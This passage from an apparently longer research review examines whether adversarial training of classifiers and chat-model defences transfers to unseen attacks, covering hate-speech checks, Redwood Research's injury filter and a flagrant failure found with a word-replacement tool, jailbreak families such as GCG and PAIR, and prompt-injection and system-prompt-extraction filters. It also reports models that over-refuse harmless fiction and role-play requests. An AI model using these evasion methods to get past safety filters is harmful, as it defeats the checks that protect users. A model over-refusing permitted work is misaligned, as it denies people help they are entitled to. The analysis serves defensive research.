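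A stricter threshold alone also can't explain the improvement. After the first round, in which 65% of entries were hateful, the classifier seemed to have become stricter, catching 91% of the hateful cases but getting only 67% of the harmless ones right, fewer than before. By the fourth version, it had improved on both, getting 95% of the hateful cases and 93% of the harmless ones right.

How far this counts as transfer depends on what the writers had practised. Vidgen and colleagues warn that the list of tricks from the second round targets weaknesses similar to those in HateCheck, and a comparison shows how similar they are:

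| What writers were asked to produce in round 2 | Matching HateCheck category |
|---|---|
| Hateful rhetorical questions | Hate phrased as a question |
| Words with spaces between the letters | Added spaces |
| Letters replaced by numbers or symbols | The same kind of spelling |
| Replies that challenge hate | Condemnations that quote hate, and those that refer to it |
| Denials that a group has some trait | Negated hateful statements |
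| Swearing without hate | Harmless profanity |
| Complaints about objects | Abuse of objects |
| Insults to one person | Abuse of individuals |

The nine matching categories contain 31% of HateCheck's cases but 58% of its harmless cases. Other categories match more loosely. For example, writers making edited copies commonly turned a hostile statement about a group into a friendly one, and HateCheck has a category of friendly statements about groups.

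Overlap with the list can't fully explain the results on hateful cases. Excluding the questions and every kind of altered spelling leaves 1,663 hateful cases, and the classifier would have got about 92% of these right even if they contained all its errors on hateful text. The first classifier caught at most 58% of all the hateful cases. For harmless text, also excluding the loose matches leaves only 207 cases, which are neutral statements about groups and slurs that members of a group use about themselves. The classifier's accuracy on these could be anywhere from 58% to 100%.

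Many of the remaining hateful cases are also familiar forms. They are short, direct statements that a group has some bad quality, a pattern second-round writers used so often that Vidgen and colleagues banned it afterwards. After removing capitals and punctuation, they also found 21 matches between their data and HateCheck. Differences in definition may explain another part of the gain. The older datasets mix hate with general toxicity, while in HateCheck and the new entries an insult to an individual is labelled harmless.

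Nobody collected a comparison set of 30,000 entries from trained writers who were not trying to fool a model, so the contribution of the adversarial setting is unknown. The result is good evidence that carefully written data with harmless counterparts can teach a classifier much of the ordinary task, but weaker evidence that the classifier will resist forms of abuse that nobody anticipated.

### Hate expressed with emoji

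*Hatemoji* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) tested a classifier trained on the same data on messages containing emoji, a form that the data's writers had barely used. The classifier, a DeBERTa model trained on the older datasets and all four text rounds, scored 95.6% on HateCheck. The researchers built HatemojiCheck, a challenge set of 3,930 short cases, and ran three new rounds in which ten trained annotators attacked the classifier with messages containing emoji. Each round produced about 2,000 entries, half of them edited copies with the opposite label.

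Writers fooled the text-trained classifier with more than 60% of their original entries in the first emoji round. In the last text round, the corresponding rate had been 28%, though against a different model. The table shows what happened after training on the new data, with all scores in percent:

| Test | Before emoji training | After one emoji round | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck (accuracy) | 95.6 | 96.1 | 96.6 |
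| Text rounds 1 to 4 (F1) | 84.7 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| HatemojiCheck (accuracy) | 77.9 | 87.9 | 87.1 |
| Adversarial emoji messages (F1) | 49.0 | 76.9 | 75.5 |

The first round produced nearly all of the improvement, and performance on plain text hardly changed. On HatemojiCheck, accuracy rose on both hateful and harmless cases, so the classifier was not simply labeling more text as hateful. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a point mean little.

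The text-trained classifier recognised 33% of hateful cases in which an emoji replaced the name of a group, compared with 99% when a word named the same group. When emoji replaced both the group and the verb or description, it recognised 3%. It did well on hateful cases in which an emoji replaced only a threatening verb, but when the emoji was friendly instead, it classified only 42% correctly. Kirk and colleagues conclude that such classifiers rely too heavily on the name of the group and ignore the sentiment of the emoji. Training on one round of emoji data raised recognition from 33% to 83% when an emoji replaced only the group, and from 3% to 79% when emoji replaced both the group and the verb or description.

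Training on adversarial text may still have helped a little. The text-trained classifier beat Perspective on HatemojiCheck, where Perspective scored 69%. It also classified 59% of the adversarial emoji messages correctly, against 51% for Perspective, even though the writers had designed the first of these messages to fool the text-trained classifier. But the two classifiers also differed in design and in the rest of their training data, so the advantage can't be attributed to the adversarial text.

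HatemojiCheck also shows that a high overall score on HateCheck can hide poor performance on neutral statements about groups. After one round of training on adversarial emoji examples, the classifier correctly classified only 45% of neutral, emoji-free statements such as "My new manager is a woman". HateCheck has only 126 neutral statements about groups, so a classifier could get all of them wrong and still score 96%. Röttger and colleagues caution that a good result on HateCheck shows only the absence of particular weaknesses.

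### What had to be collected

The text-trained classifier did best on new forms of abuse that resembled its training data. It recognised 85% of hateful cases in which emoji or numbers replaced letters, probably because writers in the text rounds had already used symbols that way. It failed when a picture replaced the group's name. Likewise, Dinan and colleagues' classifier had learned to catch figurative and negated insults in single sentences, but missed most of the replies people wrote for a conversation. Rozen and colleagues had found the same unevenness with templates, where a model handled new verbs but not new numbers.

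Of the four explanations for a gain, coverage fits this pattern best, though the pattern also suggests some real competence at recognising hate in plain language. Attacks on chatbots are an intermediate case because many of them contained open abuse that existing classifiers could already catch.

Classifiers regained much of their lost performance after training on relatively few examples of the missing form of abuse. The first emoji round added about 1,600 training entries, and Dinan and colleagues used 2,400 offensive replies for conversations. Both projects collected these examples only from writers trying to fool a model, so ordinary examples might have worked as well. The developers also had to know which form was missing.

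These classifiers date from 2019 to 2021. Moderation systems built on current language models have been trained on far more emoji and conversation, so these gaps may have closed. Sensitivity to vocabulary has lasted longer. Li and colleagues found it in one of the prompt filters they tested in 2026.

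## Attacks by people with software tools: the injury classifier

The abuse classifiers failed when attackers changed the form of the message. In an experiment by Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, the form stayed the same but the attackers got better tools. People first attacked a classifier by hand and later with software that pointed out which words to change. The researchers trained on each kind of attack in turn, so the experiment can show how well a classifier trained only on handwritten attacks and rewordings of them held up against people using the software.

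### A filter for injuries in stories

A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A classifier then estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury or made an existing one worse. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counted, including illness and death. About 2.4% of the model's sentences contained an injury. If the classifier rejected a sentence, the language model wrote another, up to 100 times.

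The filter can be very strict because the language model can generate another sentence whenever one is rejected. The researchers asked people to compare filtered with unfiltered sentences and chose the strictest threshold that barely reduced quality. A sentence passed only if its score was below about 0.2%.

They trained four DeBERTa classifiers, each with 304 million parameters, adding one kind of attack at a time to a training set of fixed size. The last two columns of the table give results on ordinary stories.

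| Classifier | Attacks added | Share of these labelled injurious | Injuries missed, of 2,447 | Harmless sentences blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | – | 2 | 25.5% |
| Manual | 1,492 written by hand | 46% | 3 | 27.0% |
| Paraphrase | 12,514 rewordings of these by GPT-3 | 21% | 2 | 27.8% |
| Final | 4,904 written with the tool | 62% | 2 | 24.5% |

Together, the attacks made up 11% of the final classifier's training set, but only about 6,400 of them described an injury. Relatively few of the paraphrases did. The researchers kept only those that the classifier let through, and many probably got through because the rewording had removed the injury.

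### How the tool works

Writing attacks by hand was tiring because contractors had to keep inventing new descriptions of injuries that the classifier would overlook. With the tool, they started from an existing story excerpt that contained an injury. The tool highlighted influential words and suggested replacements from a second language model, ranked by how much they lowered the classifier's score. Contractors picked replacements that kept the injury, and could also edit the text freely.

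Ziegler and colleagues recorded one such attack on the manual classifier. The original excerpt, in which a character expects to search through more than a hundred bodies in one building, scored 67%. After eight minutes of replacements the score was 27%, and after 23 minutes it was 0.2%, low enough to pass. By then the wording was very strange, with mummified bodies that "That Lone Wanderer" had smuggled towards the border.

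The tool helped less than an early trial suggested. In that trial, one contractor found an attack every 20 minutes with the tool, but one in three and a half hours without it. When the researchers later measured several contractors, the tool made them about one and a half times as fast. The handwritten and tool-assisted attacks are therefore closer in strength than the tenfold difference in the early trial implied.

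### Time per successful attack

The researchers measured robustness by dividing the total time that contractors spent attacking a classifier by the number of attacks that succeeded. Each day, they randomly assigned each contractor to one of the four classifiers without saying which. Other contractors then checked that each successful excerpt really contained an injury. Ziegler and colleagues give these averages in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals:

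| | Baseline classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) |
| Without the tool | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) |

Adversarial training doubled the time attackers needed with the tool and multiplied the time they needed without it by 2.2 (interval 1.5 to 3.5). In another version of their abstract, Ziegler and colleagues claim that the time without the tool tripled, which is within this interval but well above the estimate. The final classifier had trained on both handwritten and tool-assisted attacks, so all of these figures measure resistance to attack styles from its training data.

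Each classifier faced attacks aimed at itself, as in the competitions that Bowman and Dahl proposed, so this measure avoids the bias of test sets built from one model's failures. But it depends on the attackers, and people who are better trained or who try another approach might take far less time.

The measure also counts every success equally, although successes against the final classifier seemed milder. One researcher rated ten excerpts per classifier for the severity and likelihood of the injury, without knowing which classifier each had fooled. The worst excerpt that fooled the baseline revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst that fooled the final classifier only implied that someone's father had died earlier. If contractors had needed equally clear injuries in both cases, the time might have more than doubled, but ten excerpts per classifier and one rater are weak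 evidence.

Because of a mistake, the people who checked the test attacks had no "unsure" option, and they labelled many doubtful excerpts as injuries. Two checkers disagreed on 10.2% of the attacks and 0.4% of ordinary excerpts. Some of the attacks recorded as successes are therefore debatable, and clear classifier failures were probably harder to find than the averages suggest.

Even so, doubling the time is a modest gain for a filter meant to prevent every failure. A contractor would find about 37 failures in an eight-hour day at 13 minutes each, and about 18 at 26 minutes each. A reader of the project's first announcement made a similar objection and added that the first doubling is probably the easiest. The team replied that 4,900 rewrites are few for a model of this size and that larger models should learn more from each example.

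### From handwritten attacks to the tool

Training on handwritten attacks did help against people using the tool. The evidence comes from the manual and paraphrase classifiers, which had never trained on attacks made with it. Ziegler and colleagues found that contractors using the tool needed more time against each successive classifier, so the times for these two fell between the baseline's 13 minutes and the final classifier's 26.

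The gain from handwritten attacks and paraphrases may have been small. When contractors first used the tool to collect training data, they attacked a classifier already trained on both and needed about 13 minutes per success. Partway through, the researchers retrained it on the rewrites collected so far, and the time rose to 22 minutes. If the same ratio held in the final experiment, handwritten attacks and paraphrases would account for only about a 20% increase in time, and rewrites made with the tool would account for the rest of the doubling. This estimate is rough because the contractors had less practice at that stage and only needed to bring the score below 5%, compared with about 0.2% in the final test.

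Some of the gain may also come from stricter filtering. The manual and paraphrase classifiers blocked 1.5 and 2.3 percentage points more harmless sentences than the baseline, respectively. The final classifier blocked slightly fewer than the baseline, so general strictness can't explain its result.

The researchers also ran every classifier on the attacks that had fooled the others. Later classifiers missed fewer of these, and the final one resisted most attacks aimed at earlier ones. But attacks selected because they fooled one model make every other model look better by comparison, even if it is no more robust. A second baseline, trained on the same data from a different random start, would have shown how much of the improvement came from this selection. The researchers had trained 25 models for each set of training data, so they already had suitable models.

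Tool-assisted attacks are also similar to manual ones. Contractors worked with the same definition of injury in both cases, both interfaces rewarded them for a low score, and someone using the tool could still type a new sentence by hand. The experiment shows that some robustness carries over when similar people attack the same task with better software. It provides much less evidence about attackers with different habits.

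### No measurable change on ordinary stories

The misses on the 100,033 ordinary test excerpts are too few to distinguish between the classifiers. With two misses, the true rate could be from about 0.01% to 0.3%. If adversarial training had halved the rate, the expected result would be one miss instead of two, a difference too small to tell from chance. The estimated share of filtered sentences that still contained an injury was 3.0 in 100,000 for the baseline and 2.2 in 100,000 for the final classifier, and both intervals extend to zero.

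All the misses came from four excerpts, and the researchers considered only one of them clearly injurious. In that excerpt, a character compares herself with someone who has died. Only the final classifier caught it, but that classifier missed an ambiguous excerpt that the other three classifiers caught.

A reader suggested choosing a task where false alarms matter as much as misses, because a very strict threshold leaves too few errors to compare. Ziegler and colleagues had partly dealt with this by also comparing the classifiers at looser thresholds, which produce more missed injuries. They again saw no meaningful difference, which is better evidence that adversarial training did no harm than the few misses at the strict threshold.

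Kaushik and colleagues found losses on ordinary questions when adversarial questions replaced standard ones. The injury classifiers may have avoided such losses because ordinary excerpts still made up 89% of their training data. Their test was also easier, because its stories came from the same archive as the training stories. As with the stable scores on SQuAD and MultiNLI, the result doesn't show how the classifiers would do on other kinds of text, such as news reports or medical notes. The range of fan fiction was also narrow. The researchers accidentally trained the sentence-writing model on files near the start of an alphabetical list, so stories about the teenage spy Alex Rider were overrepresented.

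### A flagrant failure

In September 2022, Ziegler wrote a retrospective, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The team had aimed to build a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, and judged that it had fallen well short. Redwood Research also regretted the tone of its first announcement, which had made the results seem better than they were.

The most striking new evidence was an ending that one of the researchers wrote using the tool, in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly after snapping out a list of patrol vehicles, watercraft and night-time spying. The final classifier assigned it a 0.10% probability of injury, low enough to pass. It took about 40 minutes to find. Ziegler and colleagues print a close variant in the paper's appendix, with an exploding heart and camouflaged ships, that took about an hour.

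Contractors needed 26 minutes on average to find a failure, and most of those failures were doubtful or indirect. A member of the team found an unmistakable one with little more effort. The researchers explain that they searched for attacks differently from the contractors. The filter was meant to prevent every such failure, so one counterexample is enough to show that it fell short, although one example can't establish a failure rate and an insider who knows the classifier well is not a typical attacker.

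The exploding eyes also suggest that serious failures remained in the final classifier and that the contractors were not looking in the right places. The milder successes against that classifier therefore probably don't mean that adversarial training had left only borderline failures. In an interview, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022), Ziegler said that the contractors relied on a handful of strategies and that there were almost certainly others. He expected that training had achieved little against other kinds of attack.

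### Better reading or recognition of attacks

Redwood Research suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier "recognizing telltale signs" of the collected attacks. This recognition explanation is plausible because word-by-word replacement leaves odd phrases, such as those in the example with the mummified bodies. A classifier could learn to flag that style without getting better at detecting injuries.

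Attacks aimed at the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which seems at first to count against this suspicion. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the final classifier's remaining failures had largely existed before and that adversarial training had not created new ones. They had therefore avoided the forgetting that Kiela and colleagues warned about.

But both explanations predict this result. If the final classifier had learned to detect injury in more descriptions, its remaining failures would be descriptions that every version missed. If it had only learned to detect the contractors' style, its remaining failures would be attacks without signs of that style, which the earlier classifiers would also miss because they had no such defence. The result shows that training added some protection and removed little, but it doesn't show what kind of protection training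 added.

Another result in the retrospective is harder to reconcile with the classifier strongly recognising tool-assisted rewrites. Redwood Research found that with a rejection threshold of 50% instead of 0.2%, the classifier would have passed more than 99% of the held-out rewrites as harmless, although people had labelled 79% of the rewrites in the training set as injurious. (The paper gives this share as 62%, probably because it leaves out the "unsure" labels, which the researchers treated as injuries in training.) If the classifier had learned to identify rewrites as a group, it should have given them scores near 79%, the share treated as injurious in training. Scores below 50% suggest that it had learned to recognise neither the style nor the injuries with any confidence.

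This is compatible with the classifiers' good results at the strict threshold, where they missed few held-out attacks of the kinds they had trained on. A rewrite that scores 1% counts as caught there, even though the classifier rates it as almost certainly harmless. Contractors who collected attacks for training and validation could also stop as soon as the score fell below 5%, so many of those attacks may never have scored below the strict threshold. For the final test, the researchers required contractors to get below the strict threshold.

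The doubled attack time may therefore come from a small rise in the scores of suspicious text. The classifier may have become slightly better at recognizing edited text, at reading, or both. A direct test would use harmless excerpts that contractors had edited with the same tool. If adversarial training raised the scores of harmless and injurious rewrites equally, the classifier would be reacting to the editing. About a third of the 1,513 held-out rewrites did not carry an injury label, though some of these are ambiguous and would have to be set aside. The researchers have released the data and the classifiers, so anyone could run this comparison.

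### Borderline examples

The retrospective also offers explanations about how the project was run. The first is that contractors mostly supplied borderline injuries. They were told to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, and Redwood Research doesn't blame them for writing examples at the edge of the definition. In a typical example, one character remarks that another made something look easy the day before, and the context suggests that it was slitting a throat.

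A classifier can give an injury a low score because the injury is doubtful or because the surrounding words distract from it. Contractors found the first kind of failure more often. Training on examples of that kind teaches a classifier where people draw the line between injury and no injury. The sentence about exploding eyes is the second kind, because the man clearly dies. The contractors' examples may have contained little to help a classifier handle it.

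Redwood Research suggested rewarding contractors for the most flagrant injuries they could get past the classifier. In the interview with Filan, Ziegler proposed counting only clear injuries in testing, while labeling doubtful cases as injuries in training to provide a safety margin. The project had used the wide definition for both, so it was testing the classifiers on cases that also puzzled human readers.

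### Few updates and a small model

The researchers retrained the classifier only once while contractors were collecting rewrites with the tool. Redwood Research argued that retraining after each of many small batches would have stopped contractors from reusing the same tactics. Contractors would eventually have had to write attacks that looked like ordinary stories, which a classifier can't catch by their style. The 20-round study by Wallace and colleagues gives this idea some support, but only for new statements about the same ten paragraphs.

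A third explanation is that the model was too small. Ziegler and colleagues thought that a classifier with 304 million parameters could not learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples, and the low scores on held-out rewrites are consistent with this. They expected a larger model to do substantially better, but doubted that it would change the overall result, because the best models of the time still could not understand many things that people can.

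A commenter on the retrospective tried the exploding-eyes passage on GPT-3, a much larger model. GPT-3 did not reliably detect the violence when asked directly, but found it when prompted to go through the text sentence by sentence. The team replied that this was unsurprising because the passage came from an attack on a different model. The important measure is how easily people with the tool could find failures of GPT-3 itself, and the commenter had not tested that.

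### Weak attacks as preparation for strong ones

Redwood Research concluded that the project was not a clean negative result either, because any of these choices could explain the failure. Redwood left open how well training on weaker attacks prepares a model for stronger ones. It turned to simpler tasks, where a program can check the answers and experiments run faster.

The injury experiment provides partial evidence on transfer. Training on handwritten attacks and paraphrases gave some protection against people with the tool, who produced similar borderline injuries more quickly. Training on thousands of those borderline injuries did not prevent a researcher from finding a flagrant failure within an hour. Nobody measured how long the same search would have taken against the baseline, so adversarial training may still have slowed it. A useful follow-up would give the same attackers a fixed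 number of hours against each classifier and count only the injuries that every reader agrees are injuries.

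## Automated and other unseen attacks on chat models

The people who attacked the injury classifier had software to help them, but they still decided what to write. Chat models also face programs that generate thousands of attacks, and people who have never seen a developer's instructions for red-teamers. If training on human-written attacks also protects a model against these attackers, the model has probably learned more than the habits of the people who wrote the training examples.

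### How human-written attacks enter training

A jailbreak is an attack that gets a chat model to do something its developer has forbidden. Developers collect human-written jailbreaks through red teaming, in which they hire people to attack a model, often before its release. This is expensive, and Li, Han and colleagues (2024) note in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that few groups outside industry do it on a large scale. Smaller teams mostly rely on public collections, and Li, Han and colleagues added one with 537 successful jailbreak conversations.

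To train a chat model on these attacks, a developer pairs each one with a refusal. The training set also needs harmless requests paired with ordinary answers, or the model could learn to refuse everything. Some developers fine-tune the whole model. Others leave it unchanged and train either a small component that adjusts its internal computation or a separate filter that labels each prompt as malicious or harmless.

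A held-out-family test measures how such training transfers. Researchers sort attacks into families, train on all families but one, and test on the one they left out. They repeat this for each family i and record

R(i) = share of attacks from family i that are refused after training on every other family.

A high R(i) means little by itself, since most chat models refuse many attacks before any extra training. It is useful to compare it with the R(i) of the undefended model and of a model trained on equally many plain harmful requests, which state what the user wants without disguise. The plain requests serve as the standard data here, so the transfer gain is the difference in R(i) between the model trained on adversarial data and the one trained on plain requests.

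The same models also need to be tested on harmless prompts, including some that look dangerous. XSTest, a common test set for this, contains questions such as "How do I shoot a goal in football?" If a model refuses many of these, part of its robustness may come from refusing prompts more readily in general.

The result also depends on how the researchers group attacks into families. Two search programs with different names may work in much the same way, in which case training on one and testing on the other is an easy test.

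### One defence, three kinds of training attack

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, trained a defence on one kind of attack at a time and tested it on nine. The defence keeps the chat model's weights fixed and adjusts some of its attention heads, the components that pass information between the words of a text. It selects 20% of the heads and learns how much to strengthen or weaken each one while the model reads a prompt.

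They trained three versions, each on 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. The harmful prompts were plain requests in one version, human-written jailbreaks in another, and attacks found by the search program GCG in the third. They used five open chat models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. These are far smaller than the leading commercial models of 2026, for which comparable public tests are hard to find.

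For each model, the test contained 235 harmful prompts of each of the nine kinds. Plain requests are one of the nine, so the published average is not entirely an average over attacks. Human-written jailbreaks are another. Six are automated searches that use the target model's internals, GCG among them, and the last is PAIR, in which a second language model writes and revises the requests. The table gives averages over the five models, in percent, calculated from the results for each model:

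| Test | No defence | Trained on plain requests | Trained on human-written jailbreaks | Trained on GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests refused | 90.4 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.1 |
| Human-written jailbreaks refused | 57.2 | 94.4 | 98.9 | 93.7 |
| Six automated searches refused | 74.1 | 96.7 | 97.9 | 98.3 |
| PAIR refused | 48.9 | 93.8 | 98.5 | 92.3 |
| Average of all nine kinds | 71.2 | 96.4 | 98.3 | 97.2 |
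| Ordinary requests answered | 99.1 | 98.5 | 97.0 | 98.0 |
| Harmless lookalikes refused | 8.6 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 11.4 |

On the seven automated attacks, training on human-written jailbreaks gave an average of 98.0 and training on plain requests gave 96.3. The transfer gain from human-written to automated attacks is therefore

T = 98.0 − 96.3 = +1.7 points.

Training on GCG did not improve robustness to human-written jailbreaks. The version trained on GCG refused slightly fewer of them than the version trained on plain requests, and it also refused fewer of PAIR's attacks. Its higher overall average comes from the six automated searches, which make up two thirds of the test and resemble its training data. If the four groups in the table counted equally, it would score 95.8, compared with 96.1 for the version trained on plain requests and 98.8 for the version trained on human-written jailbreaks.

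### What the human-written jailbreaks added

Training on human-written jailbreaks raised the average by 27.1 points over the undefended models, and training on plain requests raised it by 25.2, so more than nine tenths of the improvement needed no examples of jailbreaks. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) describes another defence that works on a model's internal activity. It held up well against six families of jailbreak without training on any of them.

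This is likely because the models could already refuse. Before extra training, they refused 90% of the plain requests, and Obidov and colleagues took the refusals in their training data from the models' own behaviour. AttentionSwitch adds only about ten thousand trainable parameters to a model with billions, which leaves little capacity for new information about how attackers write. It probably makes existing refusals easier to trigger, which takes only a few plain requests in training.

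The remaining 1.9 points represent a drop of about half in the share of harmful prompts that got past the defence, from 3.6% to 1.7%. The version trained on human-written jailbreaks did better on all five models. Its advantage was largest on other human-written jailbreaks (4.5 points) and on PAIR (4.7), and only 1.2 points on the automated searches. PAIR's attacks come from a language model and read more like something a person would write. The training seems to cover one broad kind of attack, persuasion in ordinary language, whether a person or a model writes it.

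Even this small gain is doubtful for several reasons, the most serious being the size of the training sets. Obidov and colleagues also trained a mixed version of each model on five harmful prompts of each kind. The mixed version refused 72.8% of the human-written jailbreaks in the test on DeepSeek and 74.0% on OpenChat. The versions trained only on plain requests, with no human-written jailbreaks, refused 93.2% and 85.1%. Retraining the mixed version with other random seeds gave nearly the same averages, so an unlucky training run probably doesn't explain the result. Which 15 prompts are in the training set may matter as much as what kind they are.

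The trained versions also refused more ordinary requests. The undefended models failed to answer 0.9% of them, compared with 1.5% for the version trained on plain requests and 3.0% for the version trained on human-written jailbreaks. Some of the jailbreak-trained version's advantage may come from being stricter. The scores also depend on an automated judge, which disagreed with a human annotator on about 4% of a sample of replies to harmful prompts. The judge's mistakes may cancel out when versions are compared, but its error rate is larger than the difference under discussion.

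The experiment also differs from adversarial data collection, because Obidov and colleagues took their harmful prompts from four public collections instead of having writers develop them against a model. Writers who attacked these models directly, with a bonus for success, might have found weaknesses that a general collection misses. However, the cheaper way to improve the defence may be to use more examples of any kind. When the mixed training set grew from 15 harmful prompts to 60, the average rose from 96.6% to 99.1%, a larger gain than from switching from plain requests to human-written jailbreaks. Obidov and colleagues did not train a version on 60 plain requests, which would have shown whether the human-written jailbreaks were needed.

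### When training weakens a model elsewhere

Transfer can also be negative. In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, Kim, Park and Choi (2026) tuned a model to refuse some categories of attack and found that it became more vulnerable to most of the categories they left out.

A comparison method in the AttentionSwitch experiments shows a similar pattern. Obidov and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, on the same mixed set of 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. The model's refusal rate rose from 71.9% to 97.9% on human-written jailbreaks and from 71.5% to about 93% on PAIR's attacks. It fell on the other seven kinds of attack, in one case from 97.5% to 70.2%.

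The training set contained examples of two of those seven, plain requests and GCG, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. The model had also become less capable in general, with its MMLU score falling from 53% to 23%, slightly worse than guessing among four options. Even so, a developer who tested only on human-written jailbreaks would have seen a 26-point improvement and might have released the model.

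### Filters and unfamiliar collections

For filters, the best evidence on unseen attacks comes from leaving whole collections of prompts out of training. Fomin (2026, *When Benchmarks Lie*) gathered 18 public collections with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. They include direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract a password, and ordinary e-mails and questions. Fomin recorded a language model's internal activity as it processed each prompt, then trained a simple classifier on these recordings to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones.

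AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The classifier on Llama 3.1 reached 0.996 when every collection contributed to both training and test data, but 0.912 when the test collection was left out of training. Its chance of ranking a pair of prompts wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. AUC fell by 0.08 to 0.165 for classifiers on three other models.

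Six of the collections have official test sets, which allow a more direct comparison. The figures are accuracies in percent, and the two columns use different samples from each collection:

| Collection | Other prompts from it used in training | None of it used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| Jayavibhav (mixed) | 94.5 | 69.1 |
| Qualifire (mixed) | 95.8 | 77.8 |
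| Enron (harmless e-mails) | 99.2 | 82.6 |
| SafeGuard (mixed) | 97.9 | 96.7 |
| Deepset (mixed) | 80.2 | 77.7 |

The false positives in the Enron row matter as much as the results on attacks. A classifier that was not trained on these e-mails flagged about one in six of them as malicious, which would make it useless in an e-mail assistant. A test on e-mails like those in its training data would have predicted fewer than one in a hundred.

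A classifier can do well on familiar collections by recognising where a prompt comes from. Most of the collections contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so the source usually reveals the label. Another classifier that Fomin trained to identify the source from the same internal activity was right 89% of the time. But the drop also appeared on collections that contain both kinds of prompt, and Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts cause it. Seven standard remedies each changed accuracy on unseen collections by less than two points, and most lowered it slightly.

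Fomin also left whole categories of collections out of training. For collections of direct harmful requests, detection fell from 71% when only the test collection was left out to 45% when the whole category was. Detection barely changed for jailbreaks (70.8% to 69.8%) and for injections hidden in other text (62.3% to 61.6%). These small drops probably mean that the classifier had learned little about the test collection from the others in its category. They do not show that it copes well with a category it has never seen, because several mixed collections containing jailbreaks and attempts to hijack a model's instructions remained in training.

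The results also varied between language models in ways that would be hard to predict. InjecAgent is a collection of injections aimed at models that use tools. The classifier on Llama 3.1 caught 98.9% of these attacks without having trained on them, while the one on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports a much better result for AdvGuard, a filter that detects attempts to make a model reveal the developer's hidden instructions. Each test left out one of four families of attack. On average, AdvGuard caught 99.98% of the attacks from the family left out and blocked no harmless prompts. With about 1,000 attacks per test, that amounts to a single miss across all four tests.

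All four families have the same goal, which may make them easier to recognise than Fomin's mixture of goals and formats. The harmless prompts are also less of a challenge because, although new, they came from the same pool as those in training. The filter therefore only had to separate a familiar kind of harmless text from attacks that look different. Fomin's results suggest repeating the test with harmless prompts from an unfamiliar source and with harmless questions about a model's instructions. AdvGuard may pass, since transfer could work best when attacks share a single well-defined goal.

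None of these filter experiments compares training on human-written attacks with training on other data, so they don't measure how much human-written attacks improve transfer. They do show how much an ordinary held-out test can overstate a filter's performance on unfamiliar attacks. Without a test that excluded a whole collection from training, the classifiers that scored above 0.99 would have seemed finished.

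### Refusals that pass for robustness

In the AttentionSwitch experiments, a reply to a harmful prompt counts as a success if the model refuses or otherwise gives no real help. Even a model that produces only nonsense therefore gets a perfect score. OpenChat shows how far apart the two sides of the test can lie. All three defended versions in this table trained on the same mixed set of 30 prompts:

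| OpenChat | Harmful prompts refused | Ordinary requests answered | Harmless lookalikes refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 43.2% | 99.4% | 4.0% | 63.5 |
| AttentionSwitch | 91.6% | 98.2% | 4.4% | 64.0 |
| Fine-tuning of the whole model | 84.5% | 0.4% | 100% | 24.2 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 99.95% | 1.2% | 95.2% | 24.2 |

The columns after the first show that the LoRA model had stopped working, although it has the best score in the first column, with one failure in 2,115 harmful prompts. Those prompts were of nine kinds, six of which were absent from its training data. On average over the five chat models, fine-tuning the whole model gave almost the same refusal rate as AttentionSwitch (96.1% against 96.6%), but the fine-tuned models answered only a quarter of ordinary requests.

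These failures come partly from fine-tuning billions of weights on only 30 examples, fewer than any serious developer would use. Filters in actual use can have a milder form of the same problem. Fomin tested the deepset prompt-injection filter that Li, Yu and colleagues had found to reject most ordinary safe prompts. The filter caught 99.8% of the attacks but also flagged 82.4% of the harmless prompts.

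The wording of an instruction can have a similar effect. Fomin asked Llama 3.1 to judge prompts directly and tried four versions of the instruction. The model caught between 11% and 93% of hidden injections, depending on the version. It caught 93% when told to act as a security analyst, but it then also flagged 19% of harmless prompts, including 91% of the harmless e-mails in one collection. Nobody had trained the model on any attack, so the higher detection rate came only from a greater tendency to flag prompts.

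Some tests on unseen attacks can't reveal this problem. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) trains filters on four collections and tests them on five others. About 97% of the 3,296 test prompts are harmful, so a filter that blocked every prompt would be right about 97% of the time. Only about 100 harmless prompts are left for estimating false alarms.

A model may also refuse harmless requests because they resemble jailbreaks in form. *CHASE* (2026) describes a model trained on attacks that a second model found by trial and error, and claims that this training gives broader robustness than training on fixed attack templates. The trained model refuses too many harmless requests that involve fiction, role play or games. The paper presents this pattern as a strength because many jailbreaks use the same framing.

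That argument is partly right. If most jailbreaks use a few frames, a model that avoids those frames will resist many attacks it has never seen. But the model has learned to recognise a frame without learning to judge the request inside it, so it also refuses people who want help with a crime story, and it remains vulnerable to attacks that use other frames. *Steering Beyond the Support* similarly reports that two earlier defences, circuit breakers and latent adversarial training, stopped jailbreaks but refused far more borderline harmless requests.

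AttentionSwitch does much better in this respect. The version trained on human-written jailbreaks refused 11.1% of the harmless lookalikes in XSTest, against 10.3% for the version trained on plain requests. With 250 questions for each of five models, a difference of this size could be due to chance. But XSTest consists mostly of short questions with alarming words, while people who write jailbreaks often use long, elaborate set-ups. Harmless requests in that elaborate style would be a harder test of what the model had learned from the jailbreaks.

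### From automated tests to human attackers

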